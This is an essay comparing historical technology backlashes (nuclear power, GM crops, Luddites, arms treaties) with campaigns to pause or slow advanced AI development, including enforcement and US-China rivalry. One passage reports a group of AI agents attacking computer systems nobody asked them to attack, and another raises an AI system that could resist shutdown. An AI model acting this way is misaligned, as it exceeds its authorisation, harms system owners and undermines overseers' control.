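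Neither Sweden nor Kazakhstan is much like the United States or China today. Sweden could not have won an arms race, and Moscow controlled the launch codes for the weapons in Kazakhstan. Germany gave up nuclear power, a valuable source of electricity, but could replace it from other sources. The closest match is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union, then rivals, both gave up a class of missiles. These cases refute the claim that states never give up strategic technologies, but protesters did not persuade a leading power to give up its lead while a rival carried on in any of them.

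### The choice of cases in Transformer

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives a more pessimistic reading of history. It begins with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk who asked the city's ruler in the 1470s to act against the printing press, and continues with complaints about writing, newspapers and radio. Its main example is the Luddites, whose defeat it attributes to the number of people who gained from the machines. Textiles employed up to a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and most other people could look forward to cheaper cloth.

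The article's choice of cases makes failure look more common than it was. It omits nuclear power, GM crops, recombinant DNA, the Swing riots and the shearmen of the West Country, who delayed machines for years. Several of its examples are complaints by individuals, such as Plato's dislike of writing, rather than organised campaigns. Its test of success is whether workers blocked a technology entirely and in the long run, which ignores delays and changed terms and would count the Hollywood contracts as a failure.

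The explanation is more convincing than the list. It would also predict that shoppers would reject GM soya, since they had almost nothing to gain from it. For AI, Transformer expects most people to welcome benefits such as lower legal fees. But people decide whom to support based on what they expect to gain, and in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily observes that many Americans are not convinced they will be winners.

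The article also concedes that the lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants who now fear for their work outnumber the croppers and have far more influence over politics and the media. A reader adds that displaced textile workers could eventually find other jobs, whereas AI may also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move into today. If so, the people who lose out might not remain a minority.

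### Six features compared

The table compares advanced AI with the two technologies whose opponents had the clearest lasting effects.

| Feature | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already sunk | Little in Denmark, much in France | Little for food companies | Very large and rising |
| Developers | A few utilities in each country | A few seed companies | A few leaders, with others months behind |
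| Site or scarce input | Large licensed sites | Fields | Data centres and advanced chips |
| Substitutes for buyers | Other power stations | Ordinary soya and maize | Rival models, or human work |
| Division among elites | Varied, and linked to success | Wide | Wide, mostly over speed and control |
| Moving abroad | Limited | Easy for animal feed | Easy for use, harder for training |

The money already sunk into AI makes it harder to stop than a first nuclear programme. The Chinese company Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Halting training would not waste all this money, because companies could use many of the same chips to run existing models, but investors have paid for the prospect of better ones.

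Few companies can train the most advanced models. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who supports a pause, describes the target as a handful of companies with a few thousand researchers in a few cities. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a campaign that stopped new models could not recall the copies people already have.

Training also depends on advanced chips, which few companies can make. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was a lack of advanced chips, not money. That dependence gives governments a means of control they lacked over GM seed, which any farmer could plant. Campaigners can use it only by persuading a national government, because a town council's power to refuse buildings doesn't extend to chip shipments.

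Buyers of AI are in a different position from shoppers who rejected GM food in 1999. A company that dislikes one model can easily switch to another, but switching doesn't reduce how much AI is used. Doing without AI is more expensive. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code in its codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in promoting its product, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Even so, a software company that gave up AI would probably lose more than Tesco did by giving up GM soya.

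The greatest change since 2023 is in how divided elites are. In 2023, Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

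Amodei changed his mind partly because a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei treats the incident as a warning shot, meaning one that makes a danger visible before the worst has happened. In 2023, Harrison had listed the lack of a warning shot as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

Neither chief executive wants to stop building AI. Altman still thinks building smarter AI is imperative. Critics suspect the companies of seeking rules that would benefit themselves. Individual members of Congress have proposed bans on superintelligence, but their parties have not adopted the proposals, so the United States would fall short of Kolb's highest score for elite conflict.

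People can use a model over the internet without knowing which country it runs in. A local ban on running AI would therefore reduce AI use even less than Europe's restrictions on GM crops reduced its consumption of GM feed. Training is harder to move because it needs many chips in one place.

We can't just count the features that favour each side, because nobody knows how much weight each deserves. In France, for example, agreement among the main parties was enough to defeat one of Europe's largest anti-nuclear movements.

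### Harrison's advice to AI campaigners

Harrison also studied the European GM campaign at greater length. Based on that work, he thinks AI protesters should talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf while admitting the danger. Campaigners against GM food gave people someone to blame, with slogans such as "Monsatan".

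Fear for people's health also mattered in 1999, as the coverage of Pusztai's GM potatoes showed. Samin objects that if the advice worked, politicians responding to public anger might restrict useful, narrow kinds of AI and leave the most dangerous systems alone. He would rather campaigners directed politicians to scientists who can explain the danger. The moratoria on data centres give his worry some support, since they don't limit what a model can do. Harrison replies that action on CFCs had both scientific support and a public campaign.

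His second piece of advice is to find allies, especially artists, many of whom object to companies training AI on their work. He is more doubtful about groups that campaign against biased algorithms, because some of them dismiss the risk of extinction. Artists might not stay in such an alliance for long, because many could be satisfied by payment and a right of consent. Companies would then still be free to train more powerful models.

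Harrison expects pressure on companies to achieve little, although such pressure removed GM ingredients from British shops. His reasons are that AI companies were not relying on short-term profit, that people used AI in too many products to boycott it, and that many of the products were free. The first reason is weaker now that the leading companies earn much of their revenue from selling coding tools to businesses. But those customers have little reason to refuse tools that save them work.

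Employees may have more influence than customers. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Campaigners therefore have reason to be careful with disruptive tactics and personal attacks, which could alienate people inside AI companies who already want to slow down. Harrison recognises this problem and points out that GM campaigners had no such allies inside Monsanto.

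### A pause in training or limits on use

Most successful movements limited how people used a technology that already existed. Europeans knew how to grow GM maize and run reactors, but chose not to. Attempts to stop development have been rarer. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the cancelled geoengineering tests are examples, but they involved small groups of academics with little money at stake.

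Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Such a pause might meet less resistance than a limit on use, because customers would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. Kolb's comparison offers some support, since all four movements that tried to prevent a country's first nuclear programme succeeded. However, those countries had not yet built an industry with an interest in continuing.

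Campaigners want to act before deployment because they think it may be too late afterwards. Michael Dello, another reader of Harrison's essay, pointed out that people used nuclear weapons, CFCs and GM crops before restricting them, so they could see some of the results and still change course. Nobody could rely on being able to do that with an AI system that could resist being shut down. Harrison agreed that geoengineering was a closer comparison in this respect.

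Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, told the same panel that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". At present inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Enforcement would become harder if researchers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today and the number halved every year, about 3,000 would be enough after five years, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite pause than against one of a year or two.

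### Would a pause shift development elsewhere?

Critics who say a pause would backfire mainly argue that rivals would keep developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's own, milder plan for slowing down.

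Whether a pause would cost the United States its lead depends on how long it lasts and how much rivals rely on American models. Suppose that rivals are L months behind and normally advance at the same speed, and that a share s of their progress comes from studying or copying new American releases. After an American pause of P months, the lead would be:

remaining lead = L − (1 − s) × P

If American companies had a six-month lead and paused for twelve months, they would end up six months behind rivals who made all their progress independently (s = 0). They would end up level with rivals who depended on new American releases for half their progress (s = 0.5). *America First* suggests that the share of rivals' progress that depends on American releases might be high enough for the United States to slow everyone down alone, but admits that the idea is speculative and that nobody has measured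 the share.

American companies could lose their lead during a pause without any development relocating. Chinese companies would train advanced models whether or not American ones paused, just as China would have built its reactors whatever Germany did. Development would relocate only if people, money or chips moved because of the pause. Chips are the most likely to move, since American companies might buy fewer of them. Export controls could keep those chips from going to China. Anthropic, which benefits when its Chinese competitors can't buy the best chips, argues that the controls already help preserve a large American lead in computing power.

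Campaigners reply that they want an international pause, so arguments against stopping unilaterally don't address their proposal. PauseAI has asked for an international pause since it began, although some bills in Congress would bind only the United States. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox describe. Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder agreement to limit the electrical capacity of new data centres, because capacity would be easier to check than the software inside them.

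Some also question how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei doesn't adequately demonstrate the danger. A slightly better model might not bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

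An agreement would be hard to reach. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI, and the Center for American Progress urged them to use their September 2026 dialogue to discuss moderating the pace of its development. Cold War treaties also show how much compliance depends on inspection. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which had no inspections, whereas the 1987 missile treaty let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles.
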